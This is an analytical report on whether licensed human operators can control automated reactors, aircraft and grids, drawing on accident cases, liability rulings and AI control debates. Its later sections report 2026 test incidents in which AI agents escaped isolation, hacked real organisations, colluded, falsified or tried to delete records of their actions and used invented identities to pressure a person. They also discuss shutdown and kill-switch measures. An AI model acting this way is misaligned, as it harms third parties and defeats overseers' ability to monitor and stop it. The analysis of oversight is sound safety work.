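- **12:33:24.** The last link to France opens, and the system collapses.

Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* how sensible actions led to the blackout. Operators reconnected ten lines and cut exports to France, which raised the voltage by leaving less power on each line. They also disconnected some shunt reactors. Solar and wind plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When a plant cut its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, the voltage rose, and more plants disconnected.

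ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) puts the point of no return at about 12:33:18, after the third set of disconnections. An operator had 78 seconds to act before then if they noticed the voltage as soon as it began to climb, but only 21 seconds if they waited for the first large disconnection. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and could not do so in time. Bialek notes that about half of the shunt reactors in France can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly.

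*INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which contains part of the final report, records that voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds. This was too short to be classified as a voltage violation, which has to last more than 30 seconds.

Automation caused different problems. The panel found that some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated, because their owners had set the protection thresholds too low. The relays that cut off customers worked as designed, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, but they were designed for a shortage of generation. Bialek says that cutting off customers raised the voltage further, though stopping the relays would not have saved the system.

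The operators did have time to act earlier in the day. A power station that could have helped control the voltage became unavailable the evening before, and another unit replaced it only overnight. In the morning Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, studied the situation and decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. It later asked for another plant, which had not connected when the blackout began. The panel's simulations suggest that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

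EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 shunt reactors and reconnected five lines. Software that checks whether a grid could survive another failure typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so operators who switch that quickly may be relying on outdated results. pv magazine reports that the operators also had no live display of how far generators were falling short of the reactive power required of them.

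EPRI, a research institute, also criticises Europe for having no common standard for training and certifying grid operators, unlike North America. Better training might have made operators more cautious at 10:30, when high voltage had already disconnected some customers, but it could hardly have helped at 12:32. EPRI's review deserves some caution because two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for it, and generators and the grid operator have reason to blame each other. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued in its own report that the combination of events went far beyond the usual planning standard, under which a grid must survive the loss of any one component.

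The panel recommends connecting shunt reactors automatically because operators had too little time to act. Automation handles the first seconds after a generator fails for the same reason.

### Which condition failed first

The table shows whether each of the five conditions for real control held in each of the seven events. "Weak" means the condition partly held. The last column gives the first condition that failed outright.

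| Event | Independent information | Time | Skill | Authority and willingness | Working override | First to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Failed | Held | Failed | Held | Held | Information |
| Qantas 72 | Weak | Failed | Held | Held | Failed | Override |
| Air France 447 | Failed | Weak | Failed | Held | Held | Information |
| Lion Air 610 | Failed | Weak | Weak | Held | Weak | Information |
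| Ethiopian 302 | Failed | Weak | Disputed | Held | Failed | Information |
| 2003 blackout | Failed | Held | Weak | Untested | Held | Information |
| 2025 blackout | Weak | Failed | Unclear | Weak | Weak | Time |

These entries are judgements, and reasonable people could disagree with several of them. The Qantas 72 crew, for example, had been getting false warnings for two minutes before the dive, so one could say that information failed first. The 2025 operators get "weak" for willingness because EPRI, citing Red Eléctrica's own report, says they chose emergency measures in order of cost instead of effectiveness.

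Information failed first in five of the seven events, and authority failed first in none. This is a problem for anyone who relies on operator licences, because a licence mainly provides authority and some evidence of skill. The reactor operators and pilots in these events held the licences they needed. Their information and overrides depended mainly on the equipment, as they do at today's reactors.

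Sometimes a later failure mattered more than the first. Air France 447 lost its airspeed readings for about a minute and then had mostly good instruments until it hit the water. Better training would probably have saved it. At Three Mile Island, a crew that understood boiling in the reactor could have worked out that the valve was open, because temperature readings from the pipe beyond it were high and the pressure in the reactor was low.

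### The cases nobody investigates

All seven events reached the public record because something went badly wrong. Investigators rarely write a long report on a flight where the pilots corrected a fault and landed on time, or on a shift where a relay cleared a fault before anyone noticed. The table can therefore show how control fails, but not how often it fails or whether people do more good than harm.

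Four of the events followed similar incidents that ended better. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, which had the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island. Operators also cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330s or similar aircraft lost reliable airspeed readings at cruising height, and the crews kept control in all of them. The data unit that failed on Qantas 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in 2006, without causing a dive. Another Lion Air crew had flown the faulty 737 MAX safely to Jakarta the night before it crashed.

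The crews who coped were not necessarily better. The Davis-Besse operators made the same mistake as those at Three Mile Island, but their reactor was producing far less heat. The Lion Air crew that coped had an extra pilot. But all 13 crews in the BEA's review coped with false airspeed readings, which is some evidence that ordinary pilots usually manage, even though the BEA found that many of them had not followed the prescribed procedure.

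Airlines have the best data on routine corrections because some let trained observers sit in the cockpit on normal flights. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA used such data in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Observers recorded pilots dealing with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of flights, which would mean about 49 million malfunctions over ten years and roughly 244 million flights worldwide. Investigators might attribute about 310 accidents in that period to human error, if one accepts the usual estimate of 80 per cent. Pilots therefore handled around 157,000 malfunctions for every such accident.

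Many of the malfunctions were minor, and the aircraft would have landed safely if the pilots had ignored them, so this ratio is more useful as a break-even point than as a measure of how many accidents pilots prevented. If more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have caused an accident without a pilot's help, then pilots prevented more accidents than their errors caused. That seems very likely with today's airliners, since most can't choose a diversion airport or run a checklist by themselves. It would be less certain for an aircraft designed from the start to fly without a crew.

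Automation also routinely prevents accidents, but people sometimes stop it from doing so. In 2002 two aircraft were on course to collide over Überlingen in Germany. Their warning systems issued compatible instructions, one to climb and the other to descend. The crew instructed to climb obeyed a controller who told them to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. When crews follow such warnings and avoid a collision, the event usually gets only a short database entry.

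The performance of grid equipment is better documented than that of grid operators. NERC collects data on how often protection equipment acts when it shouldn't or fails to act when it should, which in recent years has been roughly 5 to 8 per cent of all operations. Most of these errors cause no blackout, partly because other equipment provides backup and partly because operators rearrange the grid afterwards. Nobody seems to publish a similar count of how often operators correct the automation or make things worse. The hundred-odd switching actions in Spain are public because a blackout followed, but such actions usually appear only in the control room's own logs.

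American companies that run reactors must report every unplanned trip while the reactor is running, including trips that operators start by hand, so the NRC can count them. But when an operator notices a drifting gauge and prevents a trip, there is usually no such report.

Collecting near misses helps only if somebody acts on them. After a near miss at Davis-Besse, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that built the reactor, warned in a February 1978 memo that operators might cut off emergency cooling too early. He asked for new instructions to prevent it. The company, which also built the Three Mile Island reactor, had still not sent them to its customers when the valve stuck there 13 months later.

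## Does a licence hold the right person responsible?

Making an operator personally answerable protects the public only if she could have prevented the harm. The operators at Three Mile Island held licences that the NRC could take away, but they never received Bert Dunn's warning. The people who failed to act on it needed no licence for their work.

### Whom regulators can punish

In the 1980s, operators at the Peach Bottom reactors in Pennsylvania were sleeping on shift. In March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. In August 1988 it proposed fines of $1.25 million for the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and between $500 and $1,000 each for 33 present and former operators.

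The NRC can also act against people without licences. Its enforcement policy, revised in 1995, provides for a conference before the agency issues an order or a civil penalty to an unlicensed individual. In 2005 the agency barred Andrew Siemaszko, an engineer at Davis-Besse, from the industry for five years over false statements about the condition of the reactor vessel. His defenders called him a scapegoat because he had asked managers for more time to clean the vessel.

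The FAA can revoke a pilot's certificate within days. On 21 October 2009, the pilots of Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis while they worked on their laptops, and didn't answer the radio for over an hour. Six days later the FAA revoked both pilots' certificates under an emergency order, which takes effect before any appeal. It later agreed to let them apply for new ones.

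NERC imposes its penalties on companies. On 26 February 2008 an engineer at Florida Power & Light (FPL) turned off protective relays at a Miami substation while looking for a fault. A short circuit followed, and about a million customers lost power. FPL agreed in 2009 to a $25 million settlement with FERC and NERC. The engineer's job did not require a system operator's certificate, so NERC had none to withdraw. NERC can discipline certified operators for gross or repeated negligence, but there seem to be no prominent cases.

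The people individually penalised at Peach Bottom and over Minneapolis had plenty of control, since they only had to stay awake or look up. An operator who drew the wrong conclusion from a misleading screen is harder to judge, because she also failed to notice something but her employer chose the screen.

### Trading punishment for information

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

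The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA collects the reports instead of the FAA because pilots would be reluctant to admit violations to the agency that can ground them. NASA removes names before it shares the reports.

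Many airlines also have an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which the company, the pilots' union and the FAA review each report together and usually respond with training instead of punishment.

Nuclear workers can take concerns to the NRC or to programmes run by their employers, but they don't always trust the employers' programmes. *EDO Principal Correspondence Control* (Saporito, 2009), a petition by a former worker and long-standing critic of FPL, reprints *Miami Herald* reports on the company's Turkey Point plant. In a 2008 survey of staff there, 29.2 per cent disagreed that the plant's programme thoroughly investigated and resolved safety issues, and more than a third disagreed that they could use it without fear of retaliation. FPL found no case of retaliation for using the programme, but workers who fear retaliation will keep quiet whether or not the fear is justified.

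An operator who follows a wrong instruction from a computer and corrects the mistake a minute later may be the only person who knows about it. If her employer punishes her for reporting it, the company will probably hear about fewer faults in its software.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the operator of an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, but to the benefit of the technology. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system over which he or she had little control. Her argument, in outline, is:

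1. Designers give most of the control to automation and expect a person to take over when it fails.
2. People are bad at taking over suddenly, especially after long periods of monitoring.
3. The rules still name the person. The FAA has made the pilot in command directly responsible for decades, and courts have upheld this.
4. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot has not officially malfunctioned.
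5. The pilot is then the only part of the system left to blame.

Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer, and she doesn't oppose it. Her evidence comes largely from news coverage. Less than two weeks after Three Mile Island, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. An Associated Press story mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. After the 2012 report on Air France 447, CNN led with the pilots' loss of control and didn't mention Airbus's known problem with the airspeed probes until the second half of its story.

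Her account of Three Mile Island is not entirely convincing. She says the operators lacked the information or authority to correct the problem, but they did have the authority. The NRC also fined the plant's owner, so the official penalty didn't fall only on the people in the control room.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was off while the software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. A prosecutor later found no basis for charging the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This fits Elish's prediction well. But police said the driver had been streaming a television programme, and she could probably have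 prevented the death by watching the road, so she had more control than Elish's term implies.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is Elish's own counterexample. It gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The manufacturer and its software got the blame in lawsuits and newspapers. Elish suggests this was because the public learned of the accidents only after months of inquiry, and because the technicians had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned.

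If that explanation is right, we would expect operators to get most of the blame soon after an accident and companies to get more of it as inquiries continue. If courts regularly held companies responsible, even when an operator made the last visible mistake, that would be evidence against the idea that responsibility stays with the operator. Elish limits her claim to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and doesn't address legal liability, so court cases test a stronger claim than hers.

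### Air France 447 in court

The pilots died in the crash, so the criminal case was against the companies. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. It found imprudence and negligence but no "certain causal link" to the deaths, according to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025). Bir (2026), in *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*, notes that the companies were still liable in civil law. The prosecutors, who had asked for the acquittal, then appealed against it.

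On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible". Airbus had underestimated the danger of the faulty probes and had not properly informed airline crews, and Air France had not adequately trained or informed its pilots. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the first court had overlooked the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. The appeal court did not rule out errors by the pilots, but Madec said "nothing can be held against them".

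The judgment mostly placed blame on those who had control. The companies chose the probes, the warnings and the training, and the pilots couldn't change any of these over the Atlantic. But holding the companies "solely and entirely" responsible probably goes too far, because the co-pilots still had the means to recover. Airbus and Air France said they would appeal, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), so this judgment may not be the last.

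The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Together, the fines come to just under €2,000 per death. Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son in the crash, told the Associated Press that he wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time, but the case concerned only the companies.

In a second French case, a Paris court gave the maximum fine on 28 September 2026 to Swiftair, a Spanish company whose aircraft had crashed in the Sahel in 2014 while flying for Air Algérie, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026). French investigators had found that ice caused false readings from the sensors controlling engine power and that the crew had not turned on the engines' anti-icing system. Both verdicts put the criminal penalty on the company even though pilots had made mistakes, but two verdicts from one country don't establish a rule.

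### The 737 MAX prosecutions

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government by misleading the FAA about MCAS, the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The department agreed to defer prosecution as part of a $2.5 billion settlement, most of which was compensation for airlines.

Prosecutors charged only one employee, Mark Forkner, the 737 MAX's chief technical pilot. He flew simulators, and his job included recommending to the FAA what pilots' training and manuals should cover. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, he learned of an important change to MCAS in November 2016 and hid it from the FAA, which then removed MCAS from its report on pilot training.

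AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* describes the evidence. After a strange simulator session, Forkner wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A senior engineer testified that he later confirmed to Forkner by telephone that MCAS could now act at low speeds. The defence replied that a simulator glitch explained the session, that there was no record of the call, and that the engineering document Boeing kept sending Forkner still contained the old description. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him in less than two hours. One juror saw a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to FLYING.

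If Forkner did know, he had real control over one important thing, the information pilots received. But he hadn't designed MCAS or decided that it should rely on one sensor, and other people at Boeing knew about the change without explaining its importance to the FAA. The Volkov Law Group's *Boeing Technical Pilot Acquitted on Criminal Charges from 737 Max Safety Scandal* criticises prosecutors for pursuing a fairly mid-level employee while senior officers and directors escaped prosecution. Forkner seems to have been a crumple zone inside the manufacturer, blamed for a failure he only partly controlled, although the jury acquitted him.

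The case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. Under a new deal in 2025, the department dropped the charge. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) gives the new deal's main terms as $444.5 million for victims' families, a fine of $243.6 million and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programmes. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025).

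O'Connor said that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but that he had no power to refuse it. *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026) reports that the families challenged the dismissal and lost in March 2026, and that the appeals court declined to rehear the case in May.

Blame therefore only partly matched control. Boeing paid, and in a civil case in 2021 it accepted sole liability for compensating the families of Ethiopian 302. But the criminal charge concerned what Boeing told the FAA, so no criminal court examined the decision to let one sensor trigger MCAS. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes", which is a natural description in a case about concealment but leaves out the design.

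These cases support a narrower version of Elish's idea. Courts can look past the operator and hold the company responsible, but this may take a decade or more. They rarely hold the individuals who made the important decisions responsible, because those people hold no licence for making them and their employers' lawyers can point to many others who were involved.

### Refusing an unsafe order

Personal liability can still help operators resist pressure from managers. A manager who wants a reactor restarted early can offer an operator a bonus but can't promise that the NRC will let her keep her licence. It is also easier for the operator to say "I could lose my licence" than "you are wrong", because she doesn't have to win an engineering argument first. If she refuses, the manager must find another licensed person, who faces the same risk.

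The threat of punishment probably does more to make operators refuse an order than to improve their monitoring, because refusing is a decision and people can't decide to notice what they have missed. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance didn't significantly change it.

The Florida blackout tripped both reactors at Turkey Point at 1:09 p.m., and FPL executives wanted them running again within 12 hours. David Hoffman, the plant's top operator, thought this was dangerous and refused to go along with it. According to UPI (2009), one of his concerns was xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons and builds up for hours after a shutdown. Operators who restart near its peak have to withdraw the control rods further, and the xenon then burns away as power rises, which makes the reactor harder to control. A nuclear engineering professor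 at Berkeley told the *Miami Herald* that restarting after 10 or 11 hours was "really asking for trouble".

Hoffman walked out at 8 p.m. and resigned before midnight. FPL denied putting cost ahead of safety and sued him for the return of a $50,000 retention bonus, which came with a promise not to criticise the company. It took a week to bring both reactors back. FPL cited the delay in its defence, but it isn't clear whether Hoffman's refusal contributed to it. According to a petitioner's letter in the NRC's *EDO Principal Correspondence*, NRC investigators apparently found no illegal discrimination against Hoffman, a conclusion the petitioner disputes.

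Courthouse News' *Disturbing Tale From Florida Nuclear Plant* summarises a lawsuit by Mark Hicks, another former FPL employee. Hicks alleged that he stopped the startup of a leaking reactor at the St. Lucie plant and refused an executive's order to proceed. He also alleged that the repair showed he was right, because workers had installed the valve incorrectly, and that FPL cut his pay and eventually fired him. Both stories became public through lawsuits, so they provide little evidence of how often managers accept an operator's refusal or how often operators give in.

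Pilots can face a different kind of pressure. After Karlene Petitt, a first officer at Delta Air Lines, gave managers a long report on safety problems, the airline sent her for a psychiatric examination. The examining doctor diagnosed bipolar disorder, which other doctors rejected. A Labor Department judge ruled in 2020 that Delta had retaliated against her and awarded her $500,000. Petitt had reported problems, not refused a flight, but her case shows that a pilot's certificate is less portable than it appears, because a pilot who loses medical clearance can't fly for any airline.

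On the grid, the hard decision is often whether to cut off customers. The task force on the 2003 blackout recommended protecting operators from liability and retaliation when they do this under approved guidelines. In February 2021, as power stations failed in a winter storm, ERCOT's operators ordered such cuts and came within about five minutes of losing the whole Texas grid. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that ERCOT was immune from lawsuits over the storm. Immunity makes it easier for an operator to give a necessary order, but it also prevents people harmed by a bad order from suing the organisation that gave it.

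### One person watching twenty reactors

The single licensed operator who watches 20 reactors remotely can give each an average of 24 minutes in an 8-hour shift. If something goes wrong at one of them without setting off an alarm, the chance that she is looking at that reactor is about 1 in 20. If she was properly checking one of the other 19, an investigator could hardly call her negligent for missing the problem.

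She could still fairly answer for her deliberate acts, such as ignoring an alarm, falsifying a log, restarting a reactor without finding out why it tripped, or approving a departure from the plant's licence. She could also still refuse to restart a reactor, if the rules required her consent. But she could not fairly answer for general vigilance, which the Peach Bottom operators and the Northwest pilots failed to maintain. The people who chose the number 20, wrote the software that ranks the alarms and approved the staffing plan would have made the important decisions.

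Regulators would also find it harder to punish an operator who runs 20 plants. Suspending her licence would leave all 20 without their operator at once, so the company would need a replacement ready. Under the proposed drone rules, the FAA would have no pilot certificate to revoke, so it would have to fine the individual or act against the company.

Penalising the company makes more sense in such a system, because the company can hire more operators or assign fewer reactors to each. But the penalty has to be large enough to matter. If an operator costs $150,000 a year, a fine like Air France's is less than the cost of employing one more for two years. FPL's $25 million settlement would pay for an extra operator for more than 160 years.

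## Could licensed operators stop an AI system that acts against human wishes?

Fines and the threat of losing a licence can influence people and companies, but not software. If an AI system worked against its owners, an operator would be useful only if she could stop it.

Researchers call this kind of failure loss of control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* reports that a United Nations scientific panel uses the term when people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It can happen suddenly or build up as human monitoring weakens.

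Humans could lose control of infrastructure suddenly or gradually. In the sudden case, an AI system does things at a plant that the operators don't want, and they have to stop it. Licensing helps here because it puts trained people with authority next to the controls. In the gradual case, legislators, regulators and companies use their ordinary legal powers to remove the operators, because the automation has worked well for years and the operators look like a waste of money. This can happen without any AI system misbehaving, and licensing does very little to prevent it, because the people removing the operators can change the licensing rules.

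### What an AI system would be up against

Sceptics usually say that people would notice a takeover and switch the AI off. The number of licensed operators strengthens this argument. The United States has more than 90 power reactors at more than 50 sites, well over a hundred grid control centres and thousands of airliners. Each has its own crew, whose members have passed background checks, and no single manager commands them all. A reactor operator can trip her reactor and a captain can refuse to take off without having to persuade anyone first. The protection equipment that backs them up mostly follows fixed logic and does not depend on AI.

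Stopping a plant is also much easier than running one. An operator can shut down a reactor with a single switch, but keeping it in service takes several hundred people to refuel it, repair pumps and replace worn parts. An AI system that locked the operators out would still need those people's cooperation to keep control of a working plant for long.

Suppose an AI system got into the controls at 50 sites, and each crew had a 1 in 100 chance of failing to stop it. If the crews' failures were independent, the chance that all 50 would fail is 0.01⁵⁰, which is effectively zero, but the chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. Separate crews would therefore protect very well against an AI system seizing every site, but much less well against it causing serious harm at one or more of them.

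Having many sites makes it very unlikely that every crew will fail, but not if the failures have a common cause. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a fault in shared software blinds every crew at once, there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they all fail, whether there are 50 sites or 5,000. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on cutting off an AI system's electricity, points out that a capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, or falsify what they see. It describes several safeguards failing together as "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange".

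Still, people can stop a vital system quickly and safely. On 13 November 2026, the FAA halted departures nationwide because a failing telecommunications network was interrupting the data that air traffic controllers use to track aircraft and talk to pilots. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were already in the air. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, controllers and pilots used the radios and radar that still worked to bring them down safely. NDTV Profit's *One Router, Over 9,000 Canceled Flights* (2026) reports that officials found no evidence of a cyberattack or AI involvement, so the controllers and pilots were dealing with broken equipment, which is easier to handle than an opponent.

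### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents (AI programs that pursue a task over many steps) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Disclosure of the incident led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*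 (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations after the company wrongly told them they had no internet access. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed. One older model kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real, while the newest one stopped by itself. The British government's AI Security Institute describes another test in its *Incident Report* (2026), in which agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented several identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

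None of these reports describes an agent reaching the controls of a reactor, an aircraft or the grid. They show that agents can go far beyond their instructions for days, cooperate with one another and try to deceive people, although nobody told them to. The incidents don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the testers had removed safeguards. OpenAI (2026) maintains in its full technical report that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the activity. The incidents also don't show that the agents wanted power over anything, since the agents were mostly trying to pass a test. Breaking into a web company's servers is also very different from moving a control rod, which at American plants depends on equipment that companies keep off the internet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Hindustan Times summit that such events were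 so far "occurring in cyberspace", though he thought they could easily occur in financial markets.

Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while three that the researchers considered frontier models did so in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the lower scores reflect less ability or more refusals. The models received information about their targets and only had to assemble the steps, and nobody carried out the plans. Frenos also sells protection against such attacks. The results suggest that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs to get started, but they provide little evidence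 about whether the attack would get past a trip switch.

### What operators can see, and how soon

No American company seems to have reported letting AI move control rods or switch high-voltage lines, so for now the sceptic's premises hold almost by default. They would be properly tested only if a company put AI into its ordinary control system, or if an AI system gained access to one without authorization. The table shows how today's equipment would serve the operator in that case.

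| | Large reactor | Airliner | High-voltage grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information that the AI doesn't supply | Separate protection channels and instruments | Standby instruments, the window and the radio | Mostly telephone calls |
| Time to act | Automatic equipment covers the first minutes | Often minutes in cruise, seconds near the ground | Hours to prepare, seconds once a collapse begins |
| Override | A manual trip, separate from ordinary controls | Disconnecting the autopilot; some flight-control limits remain | Directing generators by telephone; nobody can overrule a relay during a fault |
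| Work left after the override | Cooling the core | Flying and landing | Keeping supply and demand in balance |

Licensed operators would have the best chance of stopping an AI system at a nuclear reactor, mainly because the crew only has to keep the reactor cool once it has tripped. They would have the worst chance on the grid, which has no safe stopped state. An operator who distrusts the dispatch software has to immediately do its work some other way.

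The information in the first row matters because an AI system could alter its own records. METR's investigators found that the agents in the July attack had researched ways to edit or delete transcripts of their own actions. They also found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Any log, summary or display that passes through an AI system is therefore a weaker check on that system than an instrument wired directly to a dial.

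To stop an AI system, operators also have to understand the warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, about seven weeks before the company began stopping the test runs on 19 July. The managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had complete authority over its own tests and plenty of time, as FirstEnergy's operators did for much of the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, but in both cases the people who could have acted didn't realise that they needed to.

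The AISI case is more encouraging. Its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system, and within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had already been taking unsanctioned actions for three days, since 25 July. AISI also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Laboratory studies suggest that people become less vigilant when they mostly monitor.

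According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" for speed, with an AI monitor watching the agents. An automatic stop is not a problem in itself, since a reactor's protection system also acts without human approval. But that system responds to physical measurements, whereas OpenAI's would depend on one AI system correctly judging what another is doing.

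### Where the operator's authority runs out

Licensed operators can refuse only the orders they are given and stop only the machines they control. The November ground stop, which disrupted 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres, began with a router that a contractor was installing at a radio site in Arkansas. Even if every affected pilot and controller had been fully certified, none of them would have had any control over the router. Home batteries, car chargers and data centres that no certified operator runs leave a similar gap on the grid.

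Nor can an operator stop the AI system itself. Ruth, the reactor operator, can trip her reactor and perhaps disconnect the AI from it, but the AI may be running on servers three states away, where it can carry on with whatever else it was doing. Colgan and colleagues set out six steps that people could take against such a system, from the most precise to the most costly:

1. detecting what it is doing;
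2. cutting it off from networks and cancelling its passwords;
3. shutting down the model;
4. shutting down the data centre;
5. forcing internet companies to disconnect it;
6. cutting the electricity.

The AI developer or the data centre's operator would normally take the first four steps. A grid operator becomes relevant only at the sixth step, and a reactor operator or pilot is not relevant at any of them.

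Cutting a data centre's grid power might not stop an AI system. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent cases where data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to find. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. A grid operator can order customers cut off to protect the grid, but a rogue AI system in a data centre drawing a normal amount of power would not obviously endanger the grid. Their white paper is about a moderately dangerous system at a known location, and they accept that officials might simply ignore the legal obstacles in an outright catastrophe.

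Recent policy also focuses on developers. DW describes a kill-switch proposal from Congressman Ted Lieu under which an AI company would shut down a rogue system by disabling or throttling its own technical processes. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* discusses voluntary practices for "control incidents" that three federal agencies published on 16 October 2026. In these incidents, highly capable agents break the limits on their task or on human oversight without anyone directing them to. The practices mainly concern the training and testing of AI, and contain little guidance for the shift crew at a power plant that uses it.

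The crew may not know that an AI system is responsible. During a run of unrelated outages in November, the Homeland Security secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was behind them, though he was 98 per cent certain that they weren't cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), investigations pointed to a router, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. Conversely, an operator who mistook a hostile act for a software bug would probably call the IT department and keep the system running.

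### When stopping costs too much

The ground stop lasted about five hours, according to CBS News's *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). It affected more than 1.5 million passengers and contributed to over 18,000 cancellations in three days, according to Reuters figures in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). The FAA could justify this disruption because controllers were visibly losing data. Ordering the same stop on a suspicion about software that seemed to be working would have been much harder.

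A simple rule shows why. Leaving aside the option of waiting for more evidence, stopping is worthwhile when

probability that the AI is acting against you > cost of stopping ÷ harm that stopping would prevent

Suppose a grid company suspects that its AI dispatch software is acting against the company's wishes. Going back to manual dispatch for a day would cost $10 million and, if the suspicion is right, prevent $1 billion of damage. The company should stop the software if it thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the suspicion is right. Five years later, it has let most of its manual dispatchers go, so stopping the software would mean cutting off customers, at a cost of $400 million. The chance would now have to be more than 40 per cent. The company still has a working stop button and a certified operator to press it, but it needs much stronger evidence to justify stopping the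 software.

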